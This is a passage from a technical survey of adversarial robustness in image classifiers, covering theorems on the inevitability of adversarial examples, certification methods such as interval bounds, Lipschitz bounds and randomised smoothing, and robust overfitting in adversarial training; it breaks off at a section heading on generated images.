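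Two other results apply even to classifiers that make no errors. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator turns standard Gaussian vectors with $d$ entries into images. In the simplest case, moving the vector by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for every classifier

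$$\Pr\big[\text{some change of norm}\le\eta\text{ changes the answer}\big]\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

For $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. If one scales the images to a typical length of about $\sqrt d$, the perturbation is small by comparison whenever $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that if two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images, the probability that one perturbation changes both answers on an image is at least the bound above minus $2\delta$. The perturbation may differ from image to image, so the theorem predicts transfer between models but not universal perturbations.

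Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume that the images of a class have a probability density of at most $U$ on the cube of all possible images, where a uniform distribution has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then a random image of the class is either misclassified or within an $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of a different answer, with probability at least

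$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The exponent here includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). For uniform data and $\epsilon=1$, the probability is 99.3%, although two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are typically about 22.6 apart.

### The ceiling on certification

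No sound method can certify an input that has an answer-changing perturbation within the radius. Each theorem therefore limits certified accuracy, however good the training or the proof technique. For standard Gaussian data, if the true class does not change within the radius $r$, the share of inputs that are both correct and certifiable is at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)-r\big)$, where $\mu$ is the error rate:

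| $\ell_2$ radius | Ceiling at 1% error | Ceiling at 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 76.4% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 38.9% |

Cutting the model's error rate a hundredfold adds only about 1.4 to the radius. The bound proved by Shafahi and colleagues doesn't depend on the error rate, because it limits the probability that an input is "safe", meaning that the model classifies it correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within $\epsilon$ of it. For a uniform class, that probability is at most 0.7% at a radius of 1.

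For $\ell_\infty$ changes, the geometry of the cube barely limits robustness. Suppose the data are uniform on the cube and a classifier only checks whether the first value is above 0.5. Changing each value by up to 8/255 can alter its answer on about 6% of inputs. If the classifier instead checks whether the average of all 3,072 values is above 0.5, the same attack can alter its answer on nearly every input, because raising or lowering every value by 8/255 moves the average by six standard deviations. The data and the dimension are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the classifier. Shafahi and colleagues note that their weak $\ell_\infty$ bound is close to the best possible for the cube.

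### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

The distribution of photographs is far from uniform or Gaussian. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how far by fitting a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. They write the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. A class confined to such a small volume must have a very high density. At 32 × 32, $U$ is at least $e^{2458}$, which makes the bound by Shafahi and colleagues negative for every $\epsilon$ below about 28, a distance greater than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

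The estimates of $\lambda$ are rough. Each class had only 300 photographs, expanded to at least 30,000 by flipping, cropping and filtering so that a volume could be computed. But even if $\lambda$ were a hundred times smaller, the bound would be vacuous up to a norm of about 2.6, five times the usual $\ell_2$ limit for CIFAR-10. Pal and colleagues had already proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small volume in this way. One is guaranteed to exist if the classes are also far enough apart, but nobody knows how to check that for photographs.

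Where the theorems give numbers for real images, networks are much less robust than the bounds allow. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with 100 latent dimensions to CIFAR-10. Under their bound, a quarter of the images have an answer-changing perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm. The measured figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a possible error region that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so errors could be about five times farther away at a similar accuracy.

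Human judgement is a further difficulty for the argument, because the bound by Fawzi and colleagues applies to every classifier, including people. If natural images came from a very smooth generator with many latent dimensions, small changes would fool people too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that no such generator can describe natural images if people really are robust. With 100 latent dimensions there is no contradiction, because the bound guarantees adversarial examples only for fairly large perturbations.

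For a perfect classifier, which changes its answer only where the true class changes, the theorems show that the classes lie close together, as they would in uniform noise. The perturbations then change the true class, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. A photograph of a cat, however, is still recognisably a cat after changes of at most 8/255 per colour value.

These objections don't apply to one use of the Gaussian calculation, which requires only the noise to be Gaussian. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph moves it a distance of about 5.5. If a network misclassifies 1% of such noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within only 0.23 of an error. The errors under random noise and the adversarial examples near the noisy copies then come from the same error region. The original photograph may be farther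 from an error, because it lies at the centre of the noisy copies and is not typical of them.

High dimension does not force an adversarial example to exist near every input, at least within the certified radii. The most direct evidence is that researchers have obtained certificates for many CIFAR-10 test images, which have 3,072 dimensions.

### Higher resolution makes attacks easier

Even so, dimension has a measurable effect on trained networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, with several designs and defences, on the same images at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They measured the mean squared change per colour value enough to fool a network on 90% of the images. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet on the seed photographs, this change fell from $6.67\times10^{-4}$ at the lowest resolution to $2.19\times10^{-5}$ at the highest, a factor of 30. But the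 larger image has 39 times as many values, so the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm hardly changed, going from about 2.9 to 3.2.

The researchers leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. A simple construction suggests that much of it comes from the networks. A classifier could average each 4 × 4 block of a 256 × 256 image and pass the resulting 64 × 64 image to the low-resolution network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a change as fooling the low-resolution network alone. The low-resolution network required 14 times the change that fooled the network trained at 256 × 256. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers shrank their images by interpolation rather than by averaging blocks.

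Shafahi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with enlarged handwritten digits. They replaced each pixel with a block of identical pixels and proved that the best achievable robustness, relative to the size of the image, stays the same. But networks with ordinary training became easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, were much more vulnerable than networks trained on digits enlarged to 3,136 values, with or without adversarial training. The complexity of the images therefore seems to matter more than their number of dimensions.

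Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, assumes that the data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside the input space, which suits photographs better. For each data point $x$, the escape energy $\phi(x)$ is the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that takes it to the classifier's boundary. Huang studies how the probability of the set $\{x:\phi(x)\le\delta\}$ grows with $\delta$. Huang describes the theory's scope as structural rather than algorithmic, and treats whether a particular attack reaches the boundary as a separate question. This distinction matters for testing because an attack can fail even when $\phi(x)$ is small. The definitions also allow a boundary that stays far from all the data, so on their own they neither imply that adversarial examples are inevitable nor limit how robust a classifier of photographs can be.

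### How much of the input space does a network assign to one class?

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is the cause, but they mean the dimension of something the network learns. Their "perceptual manifold" of a class is the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and change it step by step until the network is that confident. They then compute the covariance matrix of many such samples and, from its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, the participation ratio

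$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. It is also about 10 for the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class, but about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the perceptual manifolds of an ordinary network. For an ordinary ImageNet network it exceeds 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. The values for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, were similarly high, and were no lower for a string of random letters than for "a photo of a bedroom".

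Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in nearly every direction must pass close to any photograph, so a small step is enough to enter it. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ at a random place in a $D$-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

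where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For $D=3072$ it is 510 when $d=10$, but only 2 when $d=3060$. The second term is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too short to reach the point in its own directions. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rose to its maximum.

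If this idea is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did have lower-dimensional manifolds, which were also farther from random images. The manifolds of the most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250, measured by participation ratio. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the samples were recognisable as dogs, horses or deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

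The toy formula explains less than these results suggest. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 per value has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.74. The formula also gives similar results for 250 dimensions and 10, with a first term of 470 for 250 and 510 for 10. If it described real networks, the most robust ones would already be nearly as safe as possible, yet known attacks still succeed on many images.

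The evidence across networks is correlational, and the method of measuring dimension may create part of the correlation. The search starts from uniform noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network is easy to fool, a short step from the noise reaches the required confidence, and the samples stay almost as spread out as the noise. A robust network requires longer steps, which change the samples more. Fragility would then raise the measured ratio, rather than high dimension making the network fragile. Robust networks also typically assign a probability of only 0.6–0.7 to the correct class on CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 selects inputs that are unusual for them but ordinary for a standard network.

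An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), used a different measure and found the opposite relationship for another kind of robustness. It searched random flat subspaces of the input space for images that the network classified confidently. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. If a random subspace needs at least dimension $d^*$ to meet a class's region, that region has an effective dimension of about $3072-d^*$. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network this was above 3,000 for every class, which agrees with the later result. But among the networks compared, those that coped better with corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, had class regions of higher dimension.

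## What does a robustness certificate prove, and for which inputs?

In symbols, a certificate proves the following about one model $f$, one input $x$ and one radius $r$:

$$\forall\delta:\quad \|\delta\|\le r\;\Longrightarrow\;f(x+\delta)=f(x).$$

A robustness certificate for an input $x$ proves that no perturbation within the certified radius changes the model's prediction, including perturbations from attacks that nobody has invented yet. The proof applies only to $x$, so every other input needs its own.

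### No single radius works for every input

Global robustness is a stronger property that requires every possible input to have a certificate at the same radius $r$. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that no classifier with real-valued inputs has this property unless it always gives the same answer. If we gradually blend a photograph that the model classifies as a cat into one that it classifies as a truck, the answer changes at some point, and the input at that point has differently classified inputs arbitrarily close to it. In their example, the input is a single number and the answer changes at about 0.6946. The training point 0.7 has a certificate for radii up to 0.0054, but an input at the boundary has none for any radius.

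If a classifier's scores change continuously with the input, every input without an exact tie for the top score has some positive radius within which the predicted class stays the same ($\forall x\,\exists r$). But the stronger claim that one positive radius works for all such inputs ($\exists r\,\forall x$) is false.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that trying to certify robustness is futile, and that it is wrong to call a network robust after checking inputs sampled from a data set. They are right about claims about the whole network, but a certificate for one input is not such a claim, and a correct method returns no certificate at the boundary points on which their proof relies. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, also start from the fact that robustness fails at boundary points, but treat it as the reason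 to certify individual outputs.

A method is sound if all its certificates are true, and complete if it also certifies every robust input. If a method is sound but incomplete, a missing certificate does not imply that the input is vulnerable. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) defines certificates as sound but treats completeness as optional, and warns that rounding errors can make the computed radius differ from the ideal one.

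### Carrying intervals through a network

One way to compute a certificate is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes, A and B:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad s_A=h_1,\quad s_B=h_2+0.2 .$$

At $x=(0.6,\,0.3)$ the scores are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, so the answer is A with a margin of 0.4. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.05:

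1. The inputs lie between 0.55 and 0.65 and between 0.25 and 0.35.
2. Their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and their difference between 0.2 and 0.4. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU units pass them on unchanged. If a range reached below zero, the unit would raise its lower end to 0.
3. The score for A is at least 0.8 and the score for B at most 0.6. A wins everywhere in the allowed region, which proves the certificate.

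Interval bound propagation belongs to a family of methods that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes as stepping through the network layer by layer and keeping an outer approximation of what a perturbed input can produce. The approximation may be too large but never too small, so the method is sound.

Interval bound propagation is incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a prediction that is robust. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.15, the intervals allow a score as low as 0.6 for A and as high as 0.8 for B, so there is no certificate. But these scores can't occur together, because A reaches 0.6 only if $x_1$ decreases and B reaches 0.8 only if it increases. The intervals ignore this dependence. While both units are active, the margin is $h_1-h_2-0.2=2x_2-0.2$, which stays at 0.1 or more under these changes.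 The true radius is 0.2, but interval bound propagation certifies only up to 0.1.

An exact method can recover the missing certificates by treating each pattern of active and inactive ReLU units as a separate linear problem, but $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They add that current work concentrates on incomplete methods. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not been shown by 2019 to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could express.

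### Bounding how fast the scores can change

A Lipschitz constant gives a certificate without tracking any ranges. If the vector of scores has constant $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, a perturbation of norm $r$ moves that vector by at most $Lr$. The lead of one class over another changes fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, and then it changes by $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The answer therefore can't change within the radius

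$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where $m(x)$ is the lead of the highest score over the runner-up. The cat photograph that scored 2.1 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog" would have a radius of about 0.49 in a network with $L=1$.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid $L$ for the whole network. In the small network above, the first layer stretches every vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$, the ReLU units never move two points farther apart, and the last step only adds a constant to one score. So $L=\sqrt2$, and the certified radius is $0.4/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2)=0.2$, which in this case is the exact $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary.

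The product of the layer constants is usually much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first value and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be. Ten such pairs would make it about a million times too small. Multiplying layer constants after ordinary training therefore rarely gives a useful radius. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to avoid this problem. These are usually built from layers that each have a constant of 1, and are trained to produce large margins.

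Tobler and colleagues obtain larger radii by computing a separate bound for each pair of classes. For each pair, they multiply the constants of every layer except the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of final weights. If those rows are $(3,1)$ and $(3,0)$, the difference has length 1, whereas the general formula uses about 6.1, which is $\sqrt2$ times the norm of the whole matrix. Subtracting the rows cancels any weight the two classes share, since it can't change which class scores higher. Once the bounds are known, certifying a new input takes one evaluation of the network and a few comparisons.

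### Voting over noisy copies

Interval and Lipschitz bounds depend on the network's weights. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it replaces the classifier by a vote. Let $f$ be the original classifier and $\sigma$ a noise level. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to return when every value of $x$ receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If that class has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within the $\ell_2$ radius

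$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

as Cohen and colleagues proved. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a majority of 90%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and the radius is 0.64.

The proof asks how much a perturbation $\delta$ can reduce the vote. All that is known about $f$ is that it returns the winning class on 90% of the noisy copies of $x$. Among all classifiers with this property, the vote falls fastest for one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. This is the half-space of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality again. For that classifier, the winning class keeps a share of

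$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the vote. A perturbation of norm 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to $\Phi(0.28)$, or 61%. At a norm of 0.64 it reaches 50%, and beyond that another class may win. Any other $f$ loses votes no faster, so the certificate holds for all of them.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be proved from the vote alone if the other 10% may all go to one class. If every other class has at most 5% of the vote, a more general form of the formula gives a radius of 0.73. A given network may still be robust at a larger radius than the method certifies, so the method is sound but incomplete.

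At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 28, far larger than the perturbations it protects against. Training only on clean images does not expose a network to such inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, and the original network $f$ may be as fragile as before.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, chosen so that the procedure returns a false radius at most 0.1% of the time. Fewer samples usually give a lower bound, and so a smaller radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives radii for a 90% majority at a noise level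 of 1. Halving them gives the radii at a noise level of 0.5, which are 0.27 with 50 samples, 0.38 with 100 and 0.45 with 200. With 100,000 samples, the radius is about 0.63. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, it can't exceed 1.9.

Certificates from intervals and Lipschitz constants are deterministic, whereas those from smoothing are probabilistic. The 0.1% failure probability in smoothing is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the certificate for one image wrong, not the share of future images on which an attack succeeds. Both kinds of certificate apply to a single input.

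### A classifier that memorises its certificates

A certificate at a training image covers only the ball around that image, that is, the set of all inputs within the radius. Certificates at all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images cover 50,000 such balls and say nothing about an image outside them. The following classifier has a certificate at every training image and is nearly useless:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } r \text{ of the training image } x_i,\\ \text{“cat”} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

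The classifier labels every training image correctly and gives the same label throughout the ball around it, so its certified accuracy on the training set is 100%. It labels every new image outside the balls "cat", so with ten equally common classes it is right on 10% of them, no better than chance.

The definition only makes sense if no two balls with different labels overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Balls around these images therefore don't overlap at any radius below 0.106, which is more than three times the usual 8/255.

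Whether a new image falls outside the balls depends on its distance to the nearest training image of any class. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports this distance for CIFAR-10 as an average squared difference of 0.1284 per colour value, with values scaled from −1 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 1, this is an $\ell_2$ distance of about 9.9, some 20 times the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. An image within 8/255 of a training image in every colour value would have an average squared difference at least 32 times smaller than the reported one. A typical new image is therefore far outside every ball, though a few near-duplicates may be much closer to a training image.

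Yang and colleagues' distances can't be used for this purpose. The minimum of 0.220 they report for test images is the distance to the nearest training image of a different class, so a test photograph of a cat could be identical to a training photograph of a cat without affecting it. The separation between classes is evidence that a robust and accurate classifier can exist. Yang and colleagues prove that one does exist if entire classes, not just the sampled images, are at least $2r$ apart. That classifier assigns every input to the class with the nearest possible member, which nobody can compute from a finite sample.

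*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) uses a subtler version of the memorising classifier, which returns an ordinary network's answer outside the balls instead of a fixed class. If that network is accurate but has a robust accuracy of 0%, like the standard CIFAR-10 network described earlier, the combined classifier would have perfect certified accuracy on the training set and high accuracy on unaltered test images, but attacks would still succeed on nearly all of the test images that lie far from the training set. The constant version, this version and Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier all have the same certificates at the training images, so those certificates can't distinguish between the three.

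Neural networks can represent such functions. Under assumptions that include well-separated classes, Li and Li prove that a ReLU network can approximate their function with a number of extra parameters roughly proportional to the number of training images times the number of input values per image, which is about 150 million for CIFAR-10 before constants and logarithmic factors. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study networks that fit any set of labels and keep each answer constant on a ball around its training point. Such networks exist for every radius below half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. At very small radii, they need hardly any more parameters than networks that only fit the labels, but the number needed grows with the radius. For some data sets with as many images and input values per image as CIFAR-10, a network that keeps its answers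 constant within half the largest possible radius needs at least 768 units in its first hidden layer.

The result holds for any labels, even random ones. If someone labelled the training images by rolling a die, a large enough network could still have a certificate for every label, even though the labels would contain no information about new images.

Real training doesn't usually produce anything so extreme. Some robustness carries over to new images, but it seems to weaken farther from the training data. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR network at 8/255 and found that the success of attacks on a test image correlated strongly with the image's distance from the training set. It measured distance between the values that a network computes for the images, not between their pixels.

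### Certifying the input that arrives

A certificate can be computed at runtime. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) notes that checks on a fixed set of inputs guarantee nothing about inputs outside that set. It proposes checking each input when the network receives it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the training images.

At first this seems to certify the wrong thing. The defender receives an image $z$, which may be an attacked version of some original $x$ that the defender never sees. A certificate at $z$ covers the ball around $z$, whereas the attacker started from $x$. But distance is symmetric. If the attacker moved the image by at most $r$, then $x$ is within $r$ of $z$, and a certificate at $z$ with radius $r$ covers it:

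$$\|z-x\|\le r\quad\text{and}\quad f(z+\delta)=f(z)\ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|\le r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)=f(z).$$

According to Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the standard use of a certificate is to rely on the prediction if the received input has one and otherwise abstain. For example, suppose an attacker can make changes of norm up to 0.5. If a received image has a certified radius of 0.64, the original image is within that radius and gets the same prediction, so the attack hasn't changed the answer. If the radius is 0.3, the original image may be outside it, so the defender can't tell whether the attacker changed the answer.

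A certificate computed on the received input may not cover the original when the attacker's changes can't be undone by changes of the same kind. Suppose an attacker can insert up to two words into a message. Recovering the original means deleting those words, so a certificate against further insertions doesn't cover it. For such cases, Zargarbashi and colleagues define an inverse ball, the set of all originals from which the attacker could have produced the received input. The certificate has to cover that set. When the attacker's changes are limited by an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, the inverse ball is the same as the ordinary ball.

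The attacker can still make the defender abstain. An original image with a certified radius of 0.5 keeps its answer under any attack of norm up to 0.5, but the attack may leave the received image almost on the boundary, where it gets no certificate. With Lipschitz certificates, an attack of norm $r$ reduces the radius by at most $r$, because it reduces the margin by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The same holds for smoothing, apart from sampling error. So the original image needs a radius of at least $2r$ to guarantee that it will still pass a check at $r$ after the attack.

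Certified accuracy on unaltered images therefore overstates how many attacked images will pass the check. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0, with the noise level chosen separately for each radius. Under attacks of norm up to 0.5, the answer stays right on 49% of images, but only 37% are sure to pass the check as well. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make even their prediction-only procedure, which takes less computation, abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

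Checking every input also takes time. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one evaluation of the network. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image, on a graphics card of the time. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation, but it bounds the rate of false approvals only on average over future inputs.

### A certified answer can be wrong

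Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the model misclassifies the original input, a certificate at the received input proves that the model would have made the same mistake without the attack. On a labelled test set, researchers can check both stability and correctness, and certified accuracy counts only images that pass both checks. When the model is in use, the true label is unknown, so they can check only stability.

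A classifier that always answers "cat" has a certificate for every input at every radius, but 90% of its answers on CIFAR-10 are wrong. Sun and colleagues show that such a classifier can score higher than an accurate one on the average certified radius, a common measure of progress in randomised smoothing, even though the measure counts wrong answers as zero. With two equally common classes, a noise level of 1 and 200 noisy samples per image, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.913, while one that is right on every image, with 90% of the votes for the correct class, scores 0.909. The constant classifier still scores higher when more samples are used.

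Too large a radius can also force errors. Changes within the radius might turn a photo of a cat and a photo of a truck into the same image, such as the uniform grey mentioned earlier. A model certified at that radius on both photos must then give them the same label, so it misclassifies at least one.

In practice, stability is still some evidence of correctness. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* reports that correctly classified inputs have much larger robustness radii than misclassified ones, including adversarial examples, and uses this difference to decide which inputs to accept. However, this pattern was observed in particular networks, and the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

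## How much measured robustness carries over from training data to new data?

A network that memorises its training images can be robust on all of them and fragile on any others. Real networks lose some, but not all, of their robustness on new images. Adversarially trained networks lose a lot, especially if they train for too long. Networks with certified training lose less, but they are also less robust on the training images.

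### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the 2017 adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). In each epoch, a ten-step attack altered every image by up to 8/255 per colour value. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, fell by a factor of ten after 100 epochs and again after 150.

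Shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training rarely shows this pattern. A network can fit its training set perfectly and still improve slightly on test images, so the usual practice is to train for as long as possible.

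The same thing happened on every data set tested. The table gives accuracy on test images at the epoch with the highest robust accuracy and at the end of training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data and radius | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end | Ordinary accuracy, best epoch | Ordinary accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
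| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published model and fluctuate a lot between epochs. In the other four rows, ordinary accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. The networks kept getting better at recognising new images, but more of those images had an adversarial example nearby. Ordinary test accuracy and robust accuracy on the training set don't reveal this problem, which can only be detected by attacking images that the network hasn't trained on.

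The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Choosing that epoch on the test images would inflate the result, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 images set aside from the training data. With this method, a smaller network reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% at its best epoch.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES, a newer method that balances ordinary and robust error, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, taken from an early epoch. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. The original method with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack.

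Standard remedies for overfitting worked less well than early stopping. With penalties on large weights, the smaller network ended at 47.0% robust accuracy or less. Masking parts of the images gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Wider networks were more robust, but they also overfitted. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping alone. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by another network, the best epoch reached 59.8%. This suggests that the network overfitted more because it had too few examples than because it was too flexible.

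Later work has pursued the same idea with generated images. According to Brau and colleagues, a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million such images reached a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10. The trend that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

Changing the training method can also help robustness carry over to new data. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared standard adversarial training with EDAC, a 2023 method designed for this purpose. On the same seven-layer network, EDAC raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 35.9% to 42.5% at 8/255, but made no difference at 2/255.

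### Certified training overfits less

Certified training makes a network's predictions easier to certify. One way to do this is to replace the attack in adversarial training by a bound. An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the loss it reaches is at most the true worst case, while the loss computed by interval bound propagation is at least the true worst case:

$$L_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\le\;L_{\text{interval}}.$$

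Adversarial training lowers the left side, and the simplest form of certified training lowers the right side. Many newer methods combine the two, for example by minimising $(1-\tau)L_{\text{attack}}+\tau L_{\text{interval}}$ with a fixed $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Other methods limit the network's Lipschitz constant and train it for large margins.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, studied four Lipschitz-type designs. For every design, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images at the last epoch was within half a percentage point of that at the best epoch. Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost 8.2 points between its best and last epochs.

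These networks can still overfit in other ways. One of the four designs, SortNet, normally trains with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Removing dropout widened the gap in ordinary accuracy between training and test images from 4.16 to 12.89 points. It also raised ordinary test accuracy from 53.38% to 56.09%, but lowered certified test accuracy at 8/255 from 39.72% to 37.44%. In robust overfitting, too, ordinary accuracy on new images rises while robustness on them falls.

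This gap is in ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't directly measure how much certified accuracy drops between training and test images. But certified accuracy on the training images can't exceed ordinary accuracy on them, which by these figures was about 58% with dropout and 69% without it. Certified accuracy can therefore have dropped by at most about 18 points with dropout and 32 without it, and the true drops may be much smaller.

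Mao and colleagues found that the settings published for other certified training methods often lead to strong overfitting. They increased a penalty on large weights until performance on training and held-out images roughly matched. For interval training on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the best penalty raised certified accuracy only from 55.45% to 55.99%. At 8/255, all six certified methods did best with no penalty. Training with a larger radius already strongly restricts the weights, which probably leaves the network little freedom to overfit. If so, the low certified accuracies at this radius come mainly from poor performance on the training images.

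### What generated images add

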